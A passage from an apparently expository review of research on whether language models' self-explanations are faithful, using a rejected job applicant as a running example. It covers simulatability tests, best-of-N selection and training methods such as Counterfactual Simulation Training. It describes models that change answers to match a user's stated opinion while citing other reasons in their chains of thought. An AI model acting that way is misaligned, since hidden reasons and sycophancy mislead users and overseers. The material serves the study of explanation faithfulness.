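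Trivial changes, such as deleting a comma, can alter a model's answer, so one edited application is weak evidence because the model might have reacted to any change. To check for this, as with Rastogi's irrelevant sentences, the researcher makes a similar edit that leaves the reason intact and compares the effects. The sensitivity itself may also need explaining. If a comma really did reverse a decision, an explanation that mentions only the applicant's experience is incomplete.

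Mayne and colleagues found that explanations helped simulators predict the answers of all 18 models. This counts against a stronger version of the objection, which says that models behave so erratically that a model's answer to one input is no guide to its answer to a similar one. If that were true, no explanation could help a simulator predict the next answer.

The third objection, that a language model may ignore the input and rely on what it learned in training, is the most serious. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite evidence that models keep predicting a text's sentiment after all the words that express it are removed. They note that the unchanged answer can then be evidence against an explanation that cites those words. It isn't conclusive, because the model may have used the words when they were there and relied on something else when they weren't. An edit that changes the prediction is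 therefore more informative than one that doesn't. The assumption of independence matters less, since a test can change two features together, as many of Mayne and colleagues' pairs do.

The two papers also agree on more than their titles suggest. Mayne and colleagues chose real records because they think inserted words and unrestricted rewriting produce unnatural inputs. Herrewijnen and colleagues exclude simulatability from their discussion in a footnote, saying it is rooted in faithfulness and plausibility. So they don't answer the strongest evidence on the other side, although they list Mayne and colleagues' paper among the studies of faithfulness.

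*Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful? (2024)* raises a separate objection to simulatability, that people may predict a model's answers from their own knowledge of the world instead of from the explanation. Subtracting the simulator's accuracy without an explanation removes much of this effect, but not all of it, because an explanation can remind readers of something they already knew. Giving the simulator another model's explanation, as Mayne and colleagues did, is a better control.

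Mayne and colleagues also defend their approach by pointing to a weakness in tests that look for failures, such as reasoning errors or susceptibility to misleading hints. These tests find fewer failures as models improve, and a low failure rate could mean either that explanations have become more faithful or that the test no longer works. Mayne and colleagues quote the model card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which Anthropic wrote that it had no viable dedicated evaluations of reasoning faithfulness. Measuring how much an explanation improves a simulator's predictions avoids this weakness, as long as the simulator still makes mistakes without the explanation.

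Herrewijnen and colleagues also doubt the explanations themselves. They argue that asking for an explanation can change the decision, but a system can avoid this by fixing the answer before it asks. They also argue that language models have no access to the processes behind their outputs. This is too strong as a general claim, because Plunkett and colleagues found that GPT-4o reported its random preferences far more accurately than it could have using common sense. They don't claim that the model introspected, since training may have taught it the preferences and the reports together, but a selector needs accurate reports however the model learned to produce them.

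Sycophancy and bias might lead models to give misleading reasons. To look for signs of this, Mayne and colleagues checked which changes to a record made an explanation more likely to mislead all five simulators. In predicting income, changing a person's education made this about 1.4 times as likely, while changing sex, race or age made almost no difference. On this task, the misleading explanations seem to come more from models' trouble describing how they used the most relevant features than from a tendency to hide social bias. In the moral dilemmas, changes involving social values did raise the risk, by about a tenth.

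Herrewijnen and colleagues want researchers to judge whether explanations are actionable, meaning that they help people make better decisions, instead of judging faithfulness alone. But they accept that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. If an applicant spent two years gaining experience because of A1, the model would reject her again for the gap. Actionability is therefore an additional requirement, and researchers still need a way to test faithfulness.

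### Edited inputs unlike the training data

The objection about unnatural inputs applies to older scores as well as to self-explanations. Researchers call an input out-of-distribution if it is far outside the range a model was trained on. Hase, Xie and Bansal examined this problem in a 2021 paper on explanations that rank input features by importance. If a test deletes most of an application and leaves only "18-month gap", the model was probably never trained on anything like it. Its response may depend on how it handles fragments rather than how it treats gaps.

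Zaman and Srivastava suspect that this effect explains why cutting the chain of thought short scored 0.752 with Qwen but 0.416 with Gemma. A truncated chain can be incomplete or meaningless, and two models may react to that differently whether or not the explanation was faithful. The results for replacing the chain with dots also fit this account. Paraphrasing leaves normal text in place, and its scores for the two models were almost identical, at 0.561 and 0.563.

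Retraining the model on inputs with features removed would make such inputs familiar, but it would produce a different model, which might make its predictions for different reasons. Using a language model to write natural edits avoids fragments, but the edited inputs can still be odd. When Mayne and colleagues applied Matton and colleagues' rewriting method to records of breast cancer patients, some of the rewritten records were medically inconsistent.

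Real records are safer, but they may not include the comparison that matters. There may be no applicant with the same degree and two years' experience but no gap. Using less similar applicants introduces other differences, and the simulator may then need knowledge that the explanation didn't supply. Mayne and colleagues borrow an example from Chen and colleagues in which a model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs two grams and the pea one. The model is then asked whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. Even if the explanation was faithful, the simulator has to know what weight the model assigns to a dollar bill to predict its answer.

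For the hiring model, a company could start with real applications similar to hers and invent new ones only where no real one is suitable. It could then ask people who read applications for a living to pick out the invented ones. If they can't, the invented applications are less likely to be unusual inputs for the model, although a model may respond to patterns that people miss.

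## Selecting the top-scoring explanation and training on it

A company with a set of altered applications and a score can generate several explanations of the rejection, score them all and show the applicant the one that scores highest. *Truthful or Fabricated?* (2025) describes the usual form of this method, best-of-N, in which a separate reward model scores the responses by predicting how a human evaluator would rank them. A faithfulness score can replace the reward model's score, and the generator needs no further training in either case. But the top-scoring explanation will usually be less faithful than its score indicates, even if the score is unbiased.

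### What the winner's score is worth

Let $\tau$ be a candidate's true faithfulness, which nobody can observe, and let its score be $F = \tau + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is random error. Measure both from the average candidate, so that zero is average. Suppose that $\tau$ and $\varepsilon$ are independent and normally distributed, that $\tau$ has a standard deviation of 1, and that only a quarter of the variance in scores comes from true differences. The scores then have a variance of 4 and a standard deviation of 2. For a candidate with score $f$, the expected true faithfulness is

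$$\mathbb{E}[\tau \mid F = f] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\tau, F)}{\mathrm{Var}(F)}\, f = \frac{f}{4}.$$

The highest of eight independent draws from a standard normal distribution is about 1.42 on average. The top-scoring of eight explanations therefore scores about 2.85 above the average candidate, but only about 0.71 of that reflects higher true faithfulness, and the other 2.14 is due to luck.

| Number of candidates | Winner's score above average | True faithfulness above average | Luck |
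|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.13 | 0.28 | 0.85 |
| 8 | 2.85 | 0.71 | 2.14 |
| 20 | 3.73 | 0.93 | 2.80 |
| 100 | 5.02 | 1.25 | 3.76 |

Selecting with a perfect score would yield a candidate 1.42 standard deviations above average in a pool of eight, so this score achieves half the possible gain. That is still worthwhile, but it is an average, and in roughly one case in five the winner of eight would be less faithful than the average candidate.

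Reducing the error can be a better use of computation than generating more candidates. If the company scored each of eight candidates twice, with independent errors, and averaged the two scores, the winner's expected true advantage would be 0.90, nearly as much as with 20 candidates scored once.

The calculation also assumes that the candidates differ in faithfulness. B1, B2 and B3 all give the same reason, so picking the top-scoring one raises the score without making the explanation more faithful.

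The company therefore has to check the winner with a different score, or on altered applications that it didn't use in the selection. If the errors in the two measurements are independent, the winner's expected result in the second is 0.71, its true advantage. MaNtLE's rules showed a similar drop on new examples. The check stops being independent if the company uses it to reject the winner and then tries the runner-up on the same applications, because it has then used those applications to select an explanation.

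### Errors that favour one kind of explanation

Random error at least averages out over enough altered applications, but a systematic preference for something other than faithfulness does not. Suppose the score favours long explanations. With $\ell$ for length, measured in standard deviations from the average, let

$$F = \tau + \sqrt{2}\,\ell + \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ now has a variance of 1 and length is unrelated to faithfulness. The scores still have a variance of 4, and the winner of eight is still 0.71 more faithful than average. It is also about one standard deviation longer.

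Testing on fresh applications no longer shows the whole problem, because it changes $\varepsilon$ but not the preference for length. The winner would score about 2.13 on them, three times its true advantage. Even with unlimited applications, which would remove all random error, the expected true gain would be only 0.82.

Selecting the top-scoring explanation works even less well if long explanations tend to be less faithful, perhaps because they add false reasons to the real one. In this example, once the correlation between length and faithfulness falls below about −0.71, the top-scoring explanation is on average less faithful than a random one, and choosing from a bigger pool makes it even less faithful. Detecting this requires a score that doesn't also favor long explanations.

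Such preferences are easy to build in by accident. The original counterfactual test, for example, favours verbose explanations. A reward model used as a faithfulness score would favour plausible explanations, because it is trained to predict what people like.

Training on a score can make this worse because, unlike best-of-N, which picks from what the generator already writes, it changes the generator and can make it write explanations it would hardly ever have written before. A rise in the training score is then weak evidence of faithfulness, as Zhao and Daumé's uneven results from training on PEX rankings suggested.

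### Counterfactual Simulation Training

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Peter Hase and Christopher Potts trained models on simulatability. Their main experiments use cues, which are pieces of text that push a model towards an answer, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours option B. They don't try to stop the model from following a cue. They want its chain of thought to admit the influence when there is one, and not to claim any when there is none. Counterfactual Simulation Training (CST) has five steps:

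1. The researchers create pairs of questions. In the cue version, the original question contains a cue and the altered question leaves it out. In the general version, a language model writes a related question, for example by changing "most" to "least".
2. The model answers both questions using chain of thought. By default, it writes one chain for each original question with a cue and 16 for each in the general version.
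3. A simulator reads the original question, the chain and the answer, then predicts the model's answer to the altered question. It also makes a prediction without the chain, as a baseline.
4. If none of the chains led to a correct prediction, an untrained copy of the model rewrites one, with up to ten attempts. Chains that led to wrong predictions become negative examples.
5. Training makes the successful chains more probable and the unsuccessful ones less probable. The researchers then repeat steps 2 to 5, for up to six rounds.

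A chain counts as faithful if the simulator's prediction from it was correct. For a faithful chain $r^{+}$ and an unfaithful one $r^{-}$ written for question $x$, with their answers $y^{+}$ and $y^{-}$, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -R \log p(r^{+}, y^{+} \mid x) - 0.4\,R \log\big(1 - p(r^{-}, y^{-} \mid x)\big),$$

leaving out a tiny constant that prevents numerical errors. The weight $R$ is 5 when the chain changed the simulator's prediction from wrong to right, or from right to wrong.

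The extra weight on examples where a chain corrects the simulator rewards the model for following cues as well as for admitting that it did. A chain can correct the simulator only if the simulator would otherwise have been wrong, which mostly happens when a cue has changed the model's answer. Hase and Potts chose a weight of 5 because it kept the influence of cues roughly constant in large enough models. They warn that a higher weight can increase that influence.

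In one example, a woman wrote in a forum post that she had eaten the doughnut her husband was saving. The model had to decide whether this was morally unacceptable, and the user said they thought it wasn't. The model answered "yes" without that remark and "no" with it. Before training, the model mentioned the user's opinion in its chain of thought but gave the triviality of the offence as its reason. After training, it wrote that eating the doughnut was inconsiderate, but that it would adjust its response to the user's perspective and therefore answer "no". A program that checked only for a mention of the user's opinion could have accepted both chains of thought.

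### How much the training improved

For cues, Hase and Potts measure the simulator's success by the G-mean, $\sqrt{\mathrm{TPR}\,(1 - \mathrm{FPR})}$, where the TPR and FPR are now based on which cues the simulator flags as influential. A simulator that never flags a cue scores zero, even if cues are rarely influential.

CST raised the G-mean of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, by about 35 points on a set of exam questions and by 31 to 48 points on four other datasets. On natural language inference, the share of influential cues that the simulator detected rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. For the largest Qwen3 model tested, CST raised the G-mean by 35.9 points, while describing the simulation test in the prompt raised it by only 11.1.

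The gains in simulator accuracy were far smaller with general questions, at about two points. The chains became more useful on two of the four datasets, where the advantage of seeing them rose from 1.5 to 2.4 points and from 1.5 to 3 points. On the other two, the simulator improved just as much without the chains, because the model's answers had become easier to predict.

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish between changing a model's descriptions of itself to fit its behaviour and changing its behaviour to fit the descriptions. Changing the behaviour can be useful, but it doesn't explain past decisions. If training made the hiring model rely on experience because its explanations kept citing experience, A1 would become true of the new model, but the old model would still have rejected the applicant for her gap.

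Another of Hase and Potts's experiments suggests why general questions are harder. They moved the cue from the original question to the altered one, so the model had to describe in advance how a cue would affect it. The model could only guess which cue to discuss, and a wrong guess didn't help the simulator. No explanation can cover everything that a related question might change. This is a reason to alter features that the original application contains when ranking candidate explanations.

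The method also failed on dissuading cues, which count against an answer. One was a fake programmer's comment marking an option as incorrect. These cues changed the largest Qwen3 model's answers 18% of the time, nearly as often as persuading cues (22%). But training raised the G-mean only from 53% to 57% for dissuading cues, compared with 34% to 72% for persuading cues. The model learned the training examples perfectly but didn't generalize to new questions with the same cues.

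Every question had two options, so evidence against one was evidence for the other, and the logic was the same for both kinds of cue. Hase and Potts point instead to negation, which earlier research found language models handle badly. This could matter for explanations of rejections, which often cite what an applicant lacks.

In other tests, what the models learned did carry over. A smaller model trained on exam questions improved by 28 to 47 points on three other datasets, and models also improved on types of cue they hadn't seen in training. But training on cues did not help with general questions, or vice versa.

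### Rewriting and the limits of sampling

Hase and Potts also compared CST with reinforcement learning alone, which sampled eight chains per question and rewrote none.

| | With rewriting | Reinforcement learning alone |
|---|---|---|
| Time to reach a G-mean of 78% | 2 hours | more than 10 hours |
| G-mean on unfamiliar cues | 81% | about 67% |
| Average length after training (137 words before) | 133 words | 187 words |

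Rewriting was about five times as efficient as reinforcement learning, even though the comparison used the kind of simulator that suited reinforcement learning best. Both methods had the same reward, but only reinforcement learning made the chains longer. The rewritten chains did better without the extra words. Reinforcement learning probably added length because longer chains were already more likely to pass, so rewarding the ones that passed also rewarded length.

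The figures that Hase and Potts give to illustrate the general version show how far sampling can go. A single chain is faithful about 75% of the time. With eight chains, at least one is faithful for about 85% of questions. If each chain had an independent 75% chance, the figure would be

$$1 - 0.25^8 \approx 99.998\%.$$

The failures must therefore cluster on particular questions. In an extreme case, the model never produces a faithful chain for 15% of questions, and each chain it produces for the other 85% has an 88% chance of being faithful. Sampling one chain per question would then yield a faithful chain for 75% of questions, and sampling eight, or even a hundred, would yield one for 85%. The real pattern is probably less extreme, but a bigger pool would help much less than the calculation that assumes independence suggests.

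The simulator may cause some of the clustering. Hase and Potts kept only general questions on which the simulator's own answer differed from the model's. A simulator that strongly favors its own answer may predict that the model will give it too, whatever the chain contains. The chains also come before their answers, so eight chains can lead to different answers. The 85% is therefore not quite the success rate of choosing among explanations of one fixed prediction, though similar clustering could easily occur there.

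When sampling doesn't produce a faithful explanation, a system needs another way to find reasons. In the illustration, rewriting repaired half of the remaining 15%, bringing the total to 92.5%. With cues, it repaired about 90% of the failures, because the rewriter knew about the cue and only had to state its influence. If the hiring model kept producing versions of A1, asking it about each feature of the application in turn would probably help more than drawing another hundred samples.

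### Rewarding mentions of what mattered

Cheah and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, to mention an insertion if and only if it changed the prediction. For each altered question, the model wrote 16 explanations for the same fixed answer, and training favoured those that followed the rule. Half of the insertions in the data changed the prediction, so a model that always or never mentioned the insertion would be right only half the time.

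The insertion was either a random word, such as "secretly" in a story about someone staying late to finish a colleague's report, or an opinion, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". The phi-CCT started near zero. It rose to 0.536 for Llama and 0.404 for Qwen with random words, and to 0.664 for Llama and 0.607 for Qwen with opinions. On datasets that the models hadn't trained on, it reached up to 0.691.

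These are large gains, but some of the reported numbers may be copying errors. In a separate experiment, the models learned only to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether an insertion had changed their decision. The paper gives the same figures for opinions in that experiment, 0.664 and 0.607, and the same maximum of 0.691 on new datasets. Results from different tasks and training methods are unlikely to match to three decimals.

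The models trained on yes-or-no answers could often detect an influence but still did not mention it in their explanations, and some wrote that the word had not affected their decision. A model can apparently learn to recognise what changed its answer without learning to report it.

The training carried over well to new datasets but poorly to the other kind of insertion. Llama, trained on random words, scored 0.178 on opinions. Qwen showed no such transfer, and neither model transferred from opinions to random words. This result matters most for the job applicant, because her gap is neither an inserted word nor an inserted opinion. A developer could train the hiring model on both kinds of insertion, but learning when to mention a word like "secretly" may not teach the model to mention a gap when it should.

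Explanations became shorter, especially when they didn't mention the insertion. The reward penalised unnecessary mentions, and a short explanation leaves less room for one. In Hase and Potts's experiment, reinforcement learning on simulatability made explanations longer. Both rewards changed style as well as content, and Cheah and colleagues note that very short explanations may omit context people need. Cheah and colleagues found no sign that the models had learned to copy the question to guarantee a mention.

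The labels are another weakness because Cheah and colleagues determined which insertions were influential by testing the original models, and training can change a model's decisions. Some of the gain may have come from decisions shifting to better match the old labels, but the researchers did not measure how much the decisions changed.

### Training on constructed explanations

A developer can construct better explanations and train a model to imitate them, instead of rewarding the model's own explanations. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) did this with one-word explanations in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*. They used Tulu 2, a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions, in sizes of 7 and 13 billion parameters.

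For each text, they replaced one word at a time with a blank and measured the drop in the probability of the model's prediction. With $x_{-w}$ for the text without word $w$, the influence of that word is

$$I(w \mid x) = p(\hat{y} \mid x) - p(\hat{y} \mid x_{-w}).$$

Each explanation was based on the most influential word and took one of three styles. For "I hate waking up early", which the model labels negative, the first style names "hate". The second gives the sentence with "hate" blanked out, and the third replaces "hate" to reverse the label, as in "I love waking up early". An explanation passes if the edit changes the model's prediction. The table shows the share of explanations that passed for tweets labeled positive or negative.

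| Style | 7B before | 7B after | 13B before | 13B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the word | 12.0% | 30.0% | 14.0% | 25.5% |
| Blank it out | 10.2% | 27.1% | 11.0% | 20.4% |
| Replace it | 17.3% | 24.1% | 30.3% | 59.5% |

Across three tasks, three styles and two models, the pass rate rose in 15 of 18 cases. Training on correct task labels had little benefit, so practice at the tasks doesn't explain the gains.

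A rate of 30% may be close to the maximum. Only 34.2% of the 7B model's constructed explanations for tweets passed in the first two styles. With two labels, if blanking out the most influential word doesn't change the prediction, blanking out any other single word won't either. So for about two-thirds of tweets, no one-word explanation of this kind could pass. This is the problem of redundant causes again, and training on single words can't solve it.

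Doi and colleagues found that training brought the broadest improvement in the first style, in which the model can name any number of words. It raised the 7B model's pass rate in this style from 21.6% to 45.1%. Training the 13B model on tweets in this style also raised its pass rate by 7.2 points on natural language inference and 4.4 points on news topics. Training in the other two styles didn't reliably improve explanations on new tasks, but on tweets, training in one style often improved explanations in another.

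Doi and colleagues checked whether the models had learned a fixed trick by looking at the words chosen. For tweets, these were often words like "hate" and "can't", and for news they included "Iraq" and "Google". This rules out a memorised list of words. But a model that picked the most striking word in each text would make similar choices, even if it had learned nothing about its own decisions. The training data and the tests both relied on editing single words, so the gains are also weak evidence about explanations in full sentences.

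### Trained explanations that misled strong simulators

*Would this change your answer?*, by Adam Karvonen and colleagues (2026), studies explanations that are closer to ordinary ones. An investigating model looks for unexpected behaviour in a model's responses to real users. It then edits the prompt in several ways, measures how often the behaviour occurs after each edit, and writes an explanation.

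In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a small program whose function had parameters named "max" and "min". It gave the wrong range of outputs in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b". The explanation was that the names had misled Gemma about what the code did.

The researchers trained two Qwen models on tens of thousands of these explanations. They then gave simulators a conversation and the trained model's explanation, and asked them to predict whether particular edits to the prompt would change the behaviour. The trained models' explanations helped weak simulators, but strong simulators did worse with them than with the conversation alone. The explanations made confident, specific claims that were often wrong. A strong simulator could already predict well from the conversation, so relying on these claims was more likely to make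 its predictions worse.

Tests with users' opinions show one way this training can go wrong. The model was given a dispute that someone had described online, along with the user's view on who was at fault. Before training on explanations, Qwen3 8B almost never named the user's view as its reason. Afterward, it did so in 84% of cases where the view had changed its answer and in 82% of cases where it hadn't. A score that counted only the first group would rise from 1% to 84%, even though the explanations were almost useless for telling whether the view had changed the answer. Training did help the larger, 397-billion-parameter model, whose accuracy at attributing answers to cues rose from 59% to 68% across the cue tests.

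All the models trained to explain improved on another measure, which checked whether an explanation named a single known trigger. But the same process had produced the training data and this test, so Karvonen and colleagues treat the result as preliminary. They also caution that longer explanations with more guesses can do well on such measures. The models did not improve consistently on a more independent check that used simulators.

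Training on yes-or-no predictions worked better. Another copy of Qwen3 8B was trained to predict whether a given edit would change its behaviour. In the disputes with users' opinions, it answered "yes" in 82% of cases where removing the opinion would have changed its answer, and in 9% of cases where it wouldn't have. The original model had always answered "yes". The training also helped with conversations from a different source, a broader improvement than Cheah and colleagues reported for their yes-or-no training.

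A different model trained on the same data predicted the behaviour just as well, so the training may not have given the models any special access to their own workings. A company that can run the edits doesn't need the predictions, though they could help it decide which edits to try first.

Mayne and colleagues found that untrained explanations helped, and the difference in results may come partly from the tasks. Their models explained decisions about tables of data, whereas Karvonen and colleagues chose surprising behaviour in open-ended conversations. Job applications fall between the two.

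### Sampling many answers and voting

Systems also sample several chains of thought to choose an answer by majority vote. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (Mehta, 2026) measured how this affects faithfulness on 100 school mathematics problems, with one, five or 20 chains. A chain counted as faithful if its answer differed from the one the model gave when told not to explain.

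| Model | Accuracy with 1, 5 and 20 chains | Chains counted as faithful |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78%, 90%, 86% | 54.0%, 51.0%, 49.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78%, 74.3%, 74.3% | 27.0%, 89.1%, 66.1% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 98%, 99%, 98% | 44.0%, 47.6%, 54.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81%, 86%, 83% | 26.0%, 21.2%, 21.7% |

Mehta concludes that the effect depends on the model, and suggests that Claude "overthinks" when it has to produce several chains. The design doesn't support that explanation, because the model writes each chain separately, without seeing the others. The faithfulness figure is an average over all the chains, so adding 19 more should change it only by chance, and a jump from 27.0% to 89.1% is far too large for that. A fault in how the study ran Claude or read its answers is more likely. Claude's accuracy of 74.3% is also impossible with exactly 100 problems, so some results must be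 missing.

The definition is a poor measure of faithfulness because a chain can describe a calculation accurately even if the model would have given the same answer without it. Voting also doesn't choose a single explanation, since several chains may support the winning answer. A more useful experiment would use a better test of faithfulness to compare chains that agree with the majority with those that don't.

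### Keeping only correct answers

Some researchers measure faithfulness only on questions that the model answered correctly. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, worked out how this changes the result. Let $A$ be 1 if an example passes the faithfulness test and $C$ be 1 if the original answer is correct. The difference between the pass rate among correct answers and the pass rate overall is

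$$\Delta = \frac{\mathbb{E}[AC]}{\mathbb{E}[C]} - \mathbb{E}[A] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(A, C)}{P(C = 1)}.$$

Suppose the hiring model makes 60 good decisions and 40 bad ones, and that 45 of the explanations for the good decisions and 10 of the explanations for the bad ones are faithful. Then 55% of all the explanations are faithful, compared with 75% of those for good decisions. The covariance is $0.45 - 0.55 \times 0.60 = 0.12$, and dividing it by 0.60 gives the difference of 20 percentage points.

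Pan and Pan measured this effect with arithmetic problems in which they could change an intermediate value and compute the new answer. A model passed if it answered the changed problem correctly. GLM-5.3 passed on 50.7% of all problems and 58.1% of those it had originally solved, a difference of 7.4 points. Three other models had differences of 1.6, 2.4 and 6.0 points, and of these only the 6.0-point difference was statistically significant on its own. Problems with fewer operations that could be changed were easier both to solve and to pass, which accounted for 42.8% of the gap for GLM-5.3.

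The test measures arithmetic skill more than faithfulness, because the model solves the changed problem from scratch and nobody compares its reasoning with how it reached the answer. So a model that solves one version often solves the other. The formula still holds for any faithfulness test, but the size of the bias has to be measured again for each one.

Pan and Pan recommend scoring every example where possible. A company that checked explanations only for decisions its recruiters agreed with would leave out the applicants the model wrongly rejected.
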